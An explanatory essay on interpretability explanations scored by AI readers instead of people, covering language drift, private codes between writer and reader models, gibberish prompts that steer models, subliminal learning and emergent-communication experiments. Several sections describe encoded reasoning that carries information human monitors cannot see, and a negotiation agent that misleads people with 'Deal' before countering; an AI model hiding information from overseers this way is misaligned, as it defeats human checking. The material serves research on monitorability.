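# Explanations Written for AI Readers and for Human Readers

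## What it means to score an explanation by its reader

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists through many layers, and turns the result back into text. Nobody chooses the numbers by hand or can tell just by looking at them why the model gave one answer rather than another. The field of interpretability tries to find out. Much of its output is ordinary prose, such as a line about what some part of a model responds to, a paragraph about what the model represents at a given moment, or an account of why it reached a decision.

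People were the original audience for these explanations, but now the first reader is often another language model. This model, called a model reader, attempts a task with the explanation's help, and its success rate becomes the explanation's score. A human reader is a person who reads the same text to understand or check the system. Developers can use the score to choose between explanations or to train the model that writes them, and the writing may then change to suit whichever reader does the scoring. This raises the question of whether it will become something that models can exploit and people misread.

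### The things explained

An activation is the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a copy of a model to describe each activation in a few short paragraphs.

A feature is a neuron, or a direction in activation space, that responds to some property of the input. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a set of tools for studying the company's Gemma models, introduces features as concept detectors and gives the example of the sentence "I like cats" activating a particular feature. To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a large dictionary. These directions have no names, so someone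 has to read the passages where a direction is active and describe what they have in common. The research group EleutherAI gives the example "the word 'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'".

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. The model that writes the trace is also the model being explained, and it reads the trace back as it works towards the answer. The trace therefore serves mainly as working notes, though people who monitor models for misbehaviour also rely on it as an explanation.

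For explanations of single decisions, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the program's real reasoning. They argue that a convincing but wrong explanation may be the worst outcome in this case because it has legal consequences.

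### Why models took over the reading

The first reason is the number of features. *DECODE* (2026) reports that a typical sparse autoencoder has between 16,384 and 262,144 features and calls manual inspection infeasible at that scale. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) says the largest have millions per layer.

The second is money. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, worked out what it costs to have people check a description properly. They studied neurons in image-recognition networks. Earlier crowd studies had shown raters only the images that excite a neuron most and asked whether the description fits them. A description as vague as "animal" can pass that test while also fitting thousands of images that leave the neuron silent. Oikarinen and colleagues wanted the correlation across all images instead.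 Write *a*ᵢ for the neuron's activation on image *i*, and *c*ᵢ for whether the image contains the described concept (1 if it does, 0 if not). Then

ρ = (1/N) · Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − μₐ)(*c*ᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐ σ_c),

where μ and σ are the means and standard deviations over all N images. A computer supplies the *a*ᵢ almost for free. The *c*ᵢ have to come from people, one label per image. At 6 cents for a batch of 15 images, a label costs 0.4 cents; with three raters for each of the 50,000 images in the standard ImageNet validation set, one neuron with one description comes to about $600.

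They brought this down to 72 cents by showing two raters just 90 images. A random sample of 90 would probably contain no examples of a concept as rare as "ground beetle", so they used a cheap image-and-text model to estimate which images matter, drew more heavily from those, and reweighted the result to remove the bias. Evaluating one description for each feature in a dictionary of 262,144 would still cost nearly $190,000, down from about $157 million at the full price. That is a rough comparison, since judging a passage of text takes longer than spotting a beetle in an image. By contrast, EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that using models to interpret 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small older language model, would cost $1,300 to $8,500 depending on the model used, which is under a cent per feature.

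Training also requires scoring every draft quickly and repeatedly, which people could hardly do. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, say that a human listener would be the ideal source of reward for their speaking agent, but they used a learned listener for training and people only for evaluation. Other reader tasks are impossible for a person, such as reading a paragraph and writing out the thousands of numbers it came from.

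Sometimes the model that scores an explanation is its real audience rather than a stand-in. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points to small, cheap models that monitor stronger ones or learn from their traces. For those purposes, a weaker model's score measures what the developers want to know.

### Measuring, selecting, training

A developer can use a model reader in three ways. They differ in optimization pressure, which is how far the score can move the text from what the writer would otherwise have produced.

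The mildest way to score an explanation by its reader is to measure finished text. EleutherAI treats a feature description as a classifier. A model receives the description and a few passages, and has to pick out the passages that activate the feature. If the feature activates on phrases like "don't stop" and "won't stop", a model given a description that mentions only "stop" will pick every true case and many false ones, while a model given one that mentions only "don't stop" will miss the cases with "won't". An older method asks a model, the simulator, to predict the activation at each token. Scoring doesn't change the description itself, but it can still influence how descriptions are written when researchers compare several ways of writing them and keep the one with the best average score.

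A developer can go further by selecting among drafts. The writer produces several, the reader scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the writer would produce a certain text with probability *p*, the chance that it appears among *n* independent drafts is at most *np*, so selection can make any given text at most *n* times more likely. With 20 drafts, a one-in-a-million wording has at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of being selected. Lazaridou and colleagues built one of their speakers similarly. It draws 20 captions from a captioning model with frozen weights, and training changes only the component that picks among them.

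In reinforcement learning, the third use, the score becomes a reward that changes the writer's weights. High-scoring drafts become more likely, and the altered writer produces the next round of drafts, for thousands of rounds. The factor of *n* now compounds with each round. A wording that was extremely rare at the start can end up as the writer's normal style, if training can reach it through intermediate steps that also score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train their writer this way, rewarding text from which a second model can rebuild the original activation. EleutherAI's suggestion for future work, to show a writer its past descriptions with their scores and let it try to raise its scores, falls somewhere between selection and training.

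It also matters whether the reader learns. A writer trained against a fixed reader can exploit only the habits that reader already has. If both learn together, they can settle on a private code, in which words affect the reader through a convention the pair has learned rather than through their ordinary meaning.

Reasoning traces belong with the third use, though they don't require a separate reader, since the model that writes the trace also reads it. Training usually rewards a correct final answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) analyses a version in which the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so the wording of the trace affects the reward only through the answer it leads to.

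### Legible, faithful and useful

People praise explanations for three properties and often run them together.

A text is legible if a given reader can follow it, so a definition of legibility needs to name the reader. Roytburg and colleagues complain that earlier work defines the word inconsistently, and the papers they list do assume different readers. In one the reader is a weak model that checks answers, in another a person, and in a third a strong model that looks for meaningless passages. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, define the reader more carefully than most. Their reader is a human with the language skills of whoever asked the question, so a lucid trace in Chinese scores zero if the question was in English. They also separate legibility from correctness and from whether all the needed steps are present,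 since a trace in cipher may contain every step. But a language model does their grading, so the result is a model's estimate of human legibility.

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process or state it is about. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that people should not judge faithfulness, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different tests can give different results.

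An explanation is useful if it helps a particular reader succeed at a particular task. Roytburg and colleagues measure usefulness by giving a weak model the first 2 per cent of a stronger model's trace, then 4 per cent, and so on to the end, and averaging its accuracy. Even with human readers, usefulness is weak evidence that an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, even though every highlight would be a false claim about what the model relied on.

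A made-up example shows how the three differ. A bank's model decides loan applications by postcode alone, refusing applicants from certain postcodes. A loan officer reads the explanation of one refusal, and another model has to use the same explanation to predict the bank model's decisions on other applications.

- "The applicant's income was too low." The officer follows this at once. It is false, and it does nothing for the model reader's predictions if income is unrelated to postcode. It is only legible.
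- A complete printout of the arithmetic behind the refusal, millions of lines long. Every line is true. The officer cannot follow it, and the model reader has room for only the first few pages. It is only faithful.
- "Amber amber 7." Through training with the writer, the model reader has come to treat this as "applied through the northern branch". Most of the refused postcodes lie near that branch, so its predictions come out right. The officer sees nonsense, and the bank's model never had any information about branches. It is only useful.

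The model reader's score would put the third text first.

### Four things that can happen to the text

If a developer optimizes explanations for a model reader, the text may stay plain and true. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it already understands ordinary words, and a true description is often the most helpful.

The text may instead become visibly garbled. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give the invented example "bagh kel kel 35;; ibid spl baf", which a model could learn to decode perfectly. Lazaridou and colleagues call this loss of grammar and fluency structural drift. People can no longer understand the explanation, but they can at least tell that they don't understand it.

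The text may instead be fluent but false. Šekrst and Geld imagine a description of an internal state that fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. That claim could be replaced with a false one, that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the first half is enough for the model reader to identify the state, the false version may score as well as the true one.

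The fourth possibility is fluent text that carries extra information people do not see. The model reader might extract information from the order of the sentences, or from a choice between two synonyms, that is not part of the plain meaning. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term encoded reasoning for traces that carry information this way, through codebooks or rules about position that the model has learned to write and read. Lazaridou and colleagues use a broader term, pragmatic drift, for a gap between what a person takes a message to mean and what the speaker relies on the listener to infer. Even if every visible claim were true, a person who checked them all would still miss information available to the model reader.

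These four outcomes need different remedies, and an explanation can score well with the model reader under any of them. Evidence about drift must therefore distinguish between them, which takes at least three separate checks.

| Outcome | Can a person follow the text? | Are its claims true? | Does the score hold when someone rewords the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
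| Visibly garbled | No | A person cannot tell | Nobody can reword it reliably |
| Fluent but false | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fluent with hidden information | Yes | Perhaps | No, it falls |

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues run checks of all three kinds: they grade the writing, compare claims with the passage the model was processing, and paraphrase or translate the explanations to see how much worse the reconstruction gets. Each has a weakness. Claims about the passage can be checked against it, but there is no similar record for claims about what the model was thinking. A paraphrase may remove honest detail along with any code, so a lower score is only a reason to suspect a code. A single explanation can also contain both true and false sentences.

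All the checks also need a baseline. Language models write clumsy and false explanations even when they aren't optimized against a scorer, so an error in an optimized explanation is evidence of drift only if such errors were rarer before optimization.

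## The theoretical argument: why a model's score does not fix what the words mean

The argument for expecting drift has three premises:

1. The score depends only on what the model reader does with the text.
2. Models and people take different things from some texts.
3. Optimization is strong enough to find those texts.

If all three premises hold, an optimized writer should move towards text that works on the model for reasons a person can't see. The first premise is true almost by definition, though it implies less than it seems to. The second has good experimental support. The third is the weakest, and depends on how hard the developer optimizes.

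### Twenty-four codes with the same score

A small game shows what the first premise allows. A writer sees the weather, which is sun, rain, snow or wind, and sends one of those four words. A reader sees only the word and names the weather. The four kinds of weather are equally common, and the score is the share of correct answers.

A code gives each of four kinds of weather its own word from the four English weather words. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 such codes, and a writer and reader who have learned the same one score 100 per cent, although only one of the 24 matches English. A person who reads the messages as English is right 25 per cent of the time on average, no better than guessing, because a randomly chosen code uses the English word for any given weather one time in four. Nine of the codes mislead the person about every kind of weather. The person gets no warning, because each message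 is still an ordinary English word.

Longer texts work the same way. If we reversibly scramble any writer's messages and teach the reader to unscramble them, the score doesn't change.

This makes private codes possible, but it doesn't make them likely. Suppose the writer and reader start with English and gradually swap "rain" and "snow". Halfway through, when both treat the two words as interchangeable, the score has dropped to 75 per cent, and training that raises the score would push them back towards English. A spare word, such as "fog", removes this barrier. While the writer never sends "fog", the reader's response to it doesn't affect the score, so that response can drift until the reader takes "fog" to mean rain. The writer can then use "fog" for rain, which leaves "rain" unused and able to come to mean snow. Once the writer uses "rain" for snow, "snow" is unused and can come to mean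 rain. After these three moves the two words have swapped meanings, and the score has stayed at 100 per cent.

English has a vast number of unused phrasings, so a real pair might drift a long way. The drift would be random, since the score doesn't favour these changes either. Finding out how often it happens requires experiments with trained agents.

### Pointing at a state without describing it

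If the reader is fixed and already understands English, the 24 codes no longer get the same score. Each code's score is the share of its words that keep their English meaning, so only English gets 100 per cent.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a model's score doesn't establish that an explanation is true. They divide a description of an internal state into an identifying clause, which picks out the state (the words like "sorry" in their example about bad news), and a characterizing clause, which describes what the state does. A model needs only the identifying clause to rebuild the activation.

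Their other example starts from an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the Texas feature was a step toward the answer. That step could be described as "the state where Dallas is" or "the Lone Star State". Both phrases refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin. A reader that recovered only Texas would give them equal scores. Šekrst and Geld admit that this is idealized, since a real activation contains much more than Texas and a reader would not rebuild it equally well from the two phrases.

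One objection is that words about the model's plans do affect the reconstruction. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the planned rhyme in an explanation from "rabbit" to "mouse", the resulting change in the reconstructed activation made the model rhyme on "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld reply that the score depends on where a word moves the reconstruction, so a false word that moved it to the same place would score equally well. This is correct, but how much it matters depends on how often false words move the reconstruction to the right place, which logic alone can't settle.

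Which description helps more also depends on the reader's task. If the reader had to predict the model's answer after someone swapped Texas for California, "the state where Dallas is" would help more than "the Lone Star State", because it contains the link that the prediction needs. Šekrst and Geld recommend a similar test, which is to alter the model's internal state and check whether its behaviour changes as the characterizing clause implies. The first premise therefore allows false claims wherever the reader can do its task without them being true, and a developer can reduce these cases by choosing a harder task.

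### Text that works on models and baffles people

The second premise requires texts that models and people interpret differently. The clearest examples come from prompts, the instructions people give to language models. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary prompts and collected 100 responses to each from Vicuna-7B, a small chat model. They then searched for other strings that made the same responses likely. They started each search with a prompt that GPT-4 had guessed from the responses, then replaced one token at a time, using Vicuna's gradients to pick candidate replacements.

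They compared prompts using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It is the average of log(*f*/*g*) over outputs drawn from *f*, where *f* is the distribution of responses to the original prompt and *g* is the distribution of responses to the replacement. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. One original prompt was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4's version, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. The search found a string that begins "Produ bundcules" and ends "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. The searched version had a lower divergence than GPT-4's for 92 per cent of the 100 prompts.

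These strings also worked on models that were not used in the search. GPT-4, acting as judge, gave the top rating to Gemini Pro's answers for 75 of the 100 strings, but to Claude 3 Haiku's answers for only 36. However, the original prompt has a divergence of zero by definition, so no string could score lower. Melamed and colleagues showed that garbled text can imitate a particular wording better than a paraphrase does, but not that models do better with garbled text than with clear text.

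In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), Duan, Zhao and colleagues compared garbled text with clear text. They shuffled the words of a passage, added exclamation marks, and then searched for a string from which two small models could recover the original. They asked five other models plain English questions about the resulting string. One set of passages described invented entities, so that the models couldn't answer from memory, and the other consisted of 100 simple mathematics problems.

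| Form of the passage | Accuracy on invented facts | Accuracy on simple mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled, before the search | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled, after the search | 80% | 54% |

The search recovered much of what the shuffling had destroyed, in a form that looks like noise, but plain English still did best. Duan and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on garbled instructions performed about as well as models fine-tuned on the originals. This is weak evidence that the models learned from the garbled text, because on one commonsense test Llama-3-8B scored 58 per cent after training on garbled instructions and 60 per cent after training with no instructions.

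Such strings can be partly readable. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) analyzed 208 ten-token prompts that a similar search had produced. They could delete about a fifth of the tokens without changing the output. The last token usually led naturally into the output, and many of the others were keywords loosely related to it. The four researchers also marked the tokens that looked important to them. The marked tokens had a median of 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged, against 15 for the rest, so their guesses were informative. But they could see the output while they guessed, and a person checking an explanation has nothing comparable to guide them.

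Ordinary words can have the same kind of effect as garbled text, without looking suspicious. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of the small model Gemma-3-4B and trained only that word's vector, so that asking for an answer of that kind produced a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack". Adding "Give me a *lack* answer" to ordinary questions cut the average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. On a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the phrase cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. The experiment was informal and "lack" is only one case, but few people would guess from the word's ordinary meaning that it makes both models answer more briefly.

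Researchers can also make mistakes when they translate a model's internal vectors into words. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained prompts made of vectors instead of words, then translated each prompt by replacing every vector with the nearest word in the vocabulary. They paired five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, with 62 unrelated texts. For nearly every pair, they could train a prompt that did the task and also translated into the unrelated text. The average word overlap was about 94 per cent, and accuracy fell by less than 2 per cent. The result shows that a fluent translation of a vector can be wrong about what the vector does, which is the possibility that Šekrst and Geld raise for explanations of activations. It doesn't show that models misread text, because the model never read the translated words.

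### Numbers that carry a preference

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a preference from text that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any continuation that contained anything except numbers and separators. They then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining examples and asked it about its favourite animal. In their strongest result with the standard set-up, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 per cent to 50.4 per cent.

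The effect fell to 12.9 per cent when Nief and colleagues removed the standard opening instruction that the student had seen in training. It disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, and they concluded that the effect is a by-product of training with an adapter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) later produced the effect while training all the weights of a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, so the adapter can't be the whole explanation.

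Cloud and colleagues explained the effect differently. If two models start with the same weights, training one to imitate any of the other's outputs also makes it slightly more like the other in unrelated respects. The effect should then be strongest between copies of the same model, as Tang and colleagues found. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students named the target animal with a higher probability than any control student did. Among those students, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their training data in a different order, 19 per cent of students beat every control, and their median increase was 0.8 points.

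Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same overall frequencies. This preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 per cent in a second family, OLMo. Much of the signal in Pythia was therefore how often each number appeared, which a person reading the lists would never notice, though a statistician could measure it.

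This result concerns students that train on the text. A fixed reader model that only reads an explanation can't pick up a preference this way. The result matters more when the reader learns along with the writer, particularly if both began as copies of one model, as in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method. It is also a reason to test explanations on an independent reader from a different model family.

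### How far selection can reach

Such texts therefore exist, and a few are fluent, so the second premise is true. Whether a developer's optimization would find them is a separate question, which we can answer with a simple model when the optimization consists of selecting among drafts.

Write a draft's score as *S* = *U* + *R*. *U* is the draft's usefulness to a person, and *R* is everything else that affects the model reader's success. Assume that *U* and *R* are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve across drafts and so does any weighted sum of the two. On average, the usefulness of the best-scoring of *k* drafts exceeds that of a typical draft by

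Δ*U* = *m*ₖ · (Var(*U*) + Cov(*U*, *R*)) / σₛ,

where σₛ is the standard deviation of the score and *m*ₖ is how many standard deviations the best of *k* draws lies above the mean. The term in brackets is the covariance of *U* with the score. For 25 drafts, *m*ₖ is about 1.97.

Suppose *U* and *R* vary equally and are uncorrelated. In units of their common standard deviation, σₛ is √2, so *U* and *R* each gain 1.97/√2, or about 1.39. The chosen text then contains more that only the model can use, which is a kind of drift, but it is also more useful to people. Selection makes the text less useful to people only if Cov(*U*, *R*) is below −Var(*U*). When *U* and *R* vary equally, this would require a correlation below −1, which is impossible. If the standard deviation of *R* is twice that of *U*, a correlation below −0.5 is enough. A tight word limit might produce such a correlation, because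 each cue for the model would then replace something a person needs.

Drawing more drafts doesn't change the sign of the result, and the returns diminish quickly. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives an *m*ₖ of about 3.2 for a thousand drafts and 4.9 for a million.

KL divergence is another measure of how little selection changes the writer. For the best of *k* drafts, the divergence from the original writer is at most log *k* − (*k* − 1)/*k*, or about 2.26 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for 25 drafts. Over a description of 100 tokens, that averages about 0.02 nats per token. The true divergence can be lower, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which it never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many drafts the developer draws.

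At this strength, a writer would effectively never produce the garbled prompts. If a writer gave each token of a ten-token string a probability of one in a thousand, the string would turn up once in 10³⁰ drafts. Melamed and colleagues found theirs with a gradient-based search, which can build strings that no ordinary writer would produce. A writer is much more likely to produce an odd but fluent word such as "lack".

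The bell curves are a strong assumption, which matters more as optimization gets stronger. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) analyses training in which the reward is true usefulness plus an error, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If the error is independent of usefulness and has light tails, meaning extreme values are very rare, the best policy under the penalty still increases usefulness. If the error has heavy tails, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward by occasionally producing texts with enormous error, while usefulness stays at about its starting level.

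A private code might look like such an error, a rare text with a huge *R*. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because scores such as accuracy have a maximum, so *R* can't grow without limit. But the maximum also creates a problem, because once a code gives the model reader enough information for the maximum score, making the text useful to people adds nothing to the score. Selection among 25 drafts would almost never produce such a text, but reinforcement learning might.

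### What keeps the words ordinary

The reply to this argument is that developers rarely start with a code whose words have no meanings. A fixed reader trained on human text already associates words with their usual meanings, so, as in the weather game, English has a head start. Other data from Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the head start is large. They trained new words for seven kinds of response, such as flattering or short ones, and tested how well existing English could replace each new word. Longer descriptions, which another model had compiled from Gemma's accounts of the new words, produced 83 per cent of the intended change on average. The best single-word synonyms, many of them odd, such as "lack", produced 39 per cent. The descriptions had the advantage of length, but Gemma evidently responded well to instructions in ordinary English.

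The other half of the reply concerns the writer. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, trace garbled prompts to a missing term in the search. The usual search looks for a question *q* that maximizes log *P*(*a*|*q*), the log-probability of a given answer *a*. They added log *P*(*q*), the log-probability of the question as a piece of language, and sampled questions according to the combined quantity, starting from fairly fluent ones. For 371 answers, the sampled questions were much more readable than those from three competing methods, and the model gave the answer only a slightly lower probability than it did with the original question. Developers who train a writer can get a similar effect from a warm start and a KL penalty.

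When Melamed and colleagues added a fluency term to their own search, however, the new prompts contained fewer strange tokens but imitated the originals less well. As long as garbled text scores even slightly better, a writer gains by moving towards it, so the penalty for garbled text has to outweigh that gain.

Readable text can also have the wrong meaning. In the data of Nando Tezoh and colleagues, the original question with the answer "Sebastian Vettel" was about a particular Formula 1 race in 2018. Their method produced "who the most professional racing driver is in the current century". This is close to normal English, and the model answers it correctly, but nobody could work out the original question from it. A fluency term makes text sound like something a person might write, but people can write false sentences just as fluently.

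## Experiments with agents that learn to communicate

The weather game shows that a writer and a reader can settle on a private code without lowering their score. To test whether trained networks do this, researchers had pairs of them, called agents, play games in which one has to send the other a message. Most of these experiments date from 2017 to 2020, before large language models were in wide use, and they are the earliest controlled evidence on drift. The networks were tiny by today's standards, so we can't apply their rates of drift to current models. But small games allow unusually clean tests, because the experimenters could stop one partner from learning or compare every message with a correct English one.

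### Agents that begin without language

By 2017 several groups had reported that agents trained only to succeed at a task invented languages that people could interpret. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) doubted that this was typical. In their game, A-bot sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style (such as dotted). Each attribute has four possible values, which makes 64 objects. Q-bot can't see the object but has to report two of its attributes, and only Q-bot knows which two. The bots communicate with symbols that mean nothing at the start. Each bot sends one symbol per round for two rounds, and then Q-bot answers.

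With 64 symbols each, the bots answered correctly for every object they had trained on. A-bot mostly ignored the question and sent a pair of symbols that stood for the whole object. Some objects had several pairs. For example, "14, 31" and "40, 1" both meant a filled red triangle. The bots had no pairs for objects they hadn't seen in training, and for these Q-bot got both attributes right only 25.6 per cent of the time.

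Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to 3 symbols for questions, one for each attribute, and 12 for answers, one for each value. The bots still didn't use them that way. The meaning of A-bot's second symbol depended on which symbol it had sent first, and accuracy on new objects was 38.5 per cent. The symbols took on stable meanings only when the researchers left A-bot with four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. "1" now always meant blue when Q-bot asked about colour, and accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4 per cent.

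All three codes got perfect scores on the training objects. A code with stable parts was only one of many that worked, and the bots found it after the researchers had blocked the others. The difference between the three codes showed only when the researchers tested the bots on new objects.

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) showed how easily a person could misinterpret such symbols, for example by assuming that they stand for concepts such as "beaver". Their writer and reader both see two photographs of different kinds of thing, and the writer sends one of 100 symbols to indicate the target. Bouchacourt and Baroni measured how similar each agent's internal representations were for every pair of photographs, and correlated these similarities between the agents. The correlation was 0.98, so the two agents organized the photographs in almost the same way. But the correlation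 with the image-recognition network that supplied their input was only 0.33. Two photographs of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in that network but −0.27 in the writer, while a cabin in a field and a telephone had a similarity of 0.02 in the network and 0.94 in the writer.

Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. The agents still picked the right target 95 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In a harder version of the game, the reader had seen different photographs of the same two kinds of thing, which should have encouraged the agents to use concepts. Agents trained on this version still succeeded on noise 87 per cent of the time. The symbols apparently expressed some low-level comparison between the two inputs. Someone who compiled a dictionary from the photographs that went with each symbol would have written plausible but wrong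 entries. But the task did not require concepts, since the agents only had to tell two inputs apart.

### Agents that begin with English

Other researchers started with agents that already produced English, which is closer to the situation of a language model that writes explanations. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained a network to imitate 5,808 human negotiations over books, hats and balls, and then used reinforcement learning to improve its negotiating. Lewis and colleagues froze its practice partner, a copy of the original network, because the messages diverged from human language when both copies learned. They also added one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

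These precautions kept the messages in English, but the agent still adapted to its partner. Its average score against the frozen network rose from 5.4 points out of 10 to 7.1, while its score against people went from 4.7 to 4.3. A version that also planned ahead scored 8.3 against the network and 4.6 against people. People who made a deal with this version conceded more than they had to the original network, but 43 per cent of the negotiations ended without a deal. Repeating the same demand worked better on the network than on people. The planning version also often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it had learned from the human dialogues that partners rarely keep bargaining after such an opening. The scores depend on tactics as well as wording, so they don't measure drift alone. They do show that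 a gain with a frozen model reader can fail to carry over to people even when the text is fluent.

Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured this drift with a translation game in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. They connected two small translation networks, one that turned a French sentence into English and another that turned that English into German. The first network's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, and no part of the reward evaluated the English. Because the sentences were image captions with human translations in all three languages, the researchers could score the English and the German separately. They used BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

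Training raised the German score from 16.30 to 24.51 and lowered the English score from 27.18 to 12.38. When Lee and colleagues froze the first network, so that the English could not change, the German score still reached 22.37. About three quarters of the German improvement therefore came from the second network learning to translate captions. Only the last two points or so were gained while the English score fell sharply.

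Some of the damage was obvious, such as "watching on the table table table table". But one pair of networks had given a word a new meaning. For a French sentence about a child sitting on a rock, the first network wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", from which the second correctly produced the German for "a child sits on a rock". "Punk" appeared in 15 of the 35 test sentences whose English reference contained "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words. The weather game allows this kind of change, and here it happened without anyone setting it up.

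Lazaridou and colleagues sorted such failures into types. The repeated "table" is an example of structural drift. "Punk" is an example of semantic drift, in which a message no longer literally fits what it describes. They measured structural drift by the probability of a message under an ordinary language model, and semantic drift by its probability under a model that is also given the picture. Pragmatic drift has no such measure because it depends on how a person would interpret the message. They therefore compared how often the writer's own reader and people succeeded. In their game, the reader chooses between two similar cartoon scenes, so guessing succeeds half the time.

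| Training of the writer | Success with its own reader | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only, no English at the start | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning only, no reward | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captioning, then reward with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Reward for choosing among 20 captions (best version) | 83% | 86% |

The captions from the writer that did best with its own reader were useless to people. Adding a KL penalty restored most of the grammar, but people still did worse with that writer's captions than with the plain captioner's. Selecting among finished captions was the only method in the table that helped both the writer's own reader and people, which fits the earlier argument that selection can't change text much.

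Lazaridou and colleagues also tried to isolate pragmatic drift. They had the writer choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When training changed only the component that makes the choice, the model reader succeeded 88 per cent of the time and people 92 per cent. When training could also change how both agents processed the images, the model reader reached 96 per cent and people fell to 88 per cent. In one case the model reader chose the correct scene from the message "Mike has a hat", although it was true of both scenes. The two agents had presumably come to use the message for something more specific, such as a yellow hat or even a difference in pixel brightness.

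By itself, the model reader's improvement is weak evidence of a private convention, because better image processing would also help the model. People's decline is stronger evidence, but it is only four points, about twice its standard error if each human figure rests on 400 judgements, as in the main comparison. The experiment makes it plausible that true, fluent text can contain hidden conventions, but doesn't show how common they are.

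### The same captions for a retriever and for people

Image captioning allows the most direct comparison of human and AI readers, because a person and a model can attempt the same task of picking out a picture from its caption. Two studies by overlapping teams seem to reach opposite conclusions.

In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) used sets of ten frames from the same video scene. A standard captioning network, ClipCap, described the target frame without seeing the other nine. The frames also had captions written by people who had seen all ten. A neural retriever based on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, then chose a frame for each caption, as did 36 crowd workers.

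| Captions | Retriever's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 16.3% | 54.3% |
| Written by ClipCap | 50.0% | 12.8% |

Guessing gives 10 per cent, so people learned almost nothing from the neural captions. The retriever scored 50 per cent because Dessì and colleagues built the sample from 522 sets that it had got right with these captions and 522 that it had got wrong. On the whole collection it scored 27.9 per cent with neural captions and 17.4 per cent with human ones. People would still score lower than the retriever with neural captions on the whole collection. Even if all their correct answers had been on sets that the retriever got wrong, their accuracy there would be only about 18 per cent.

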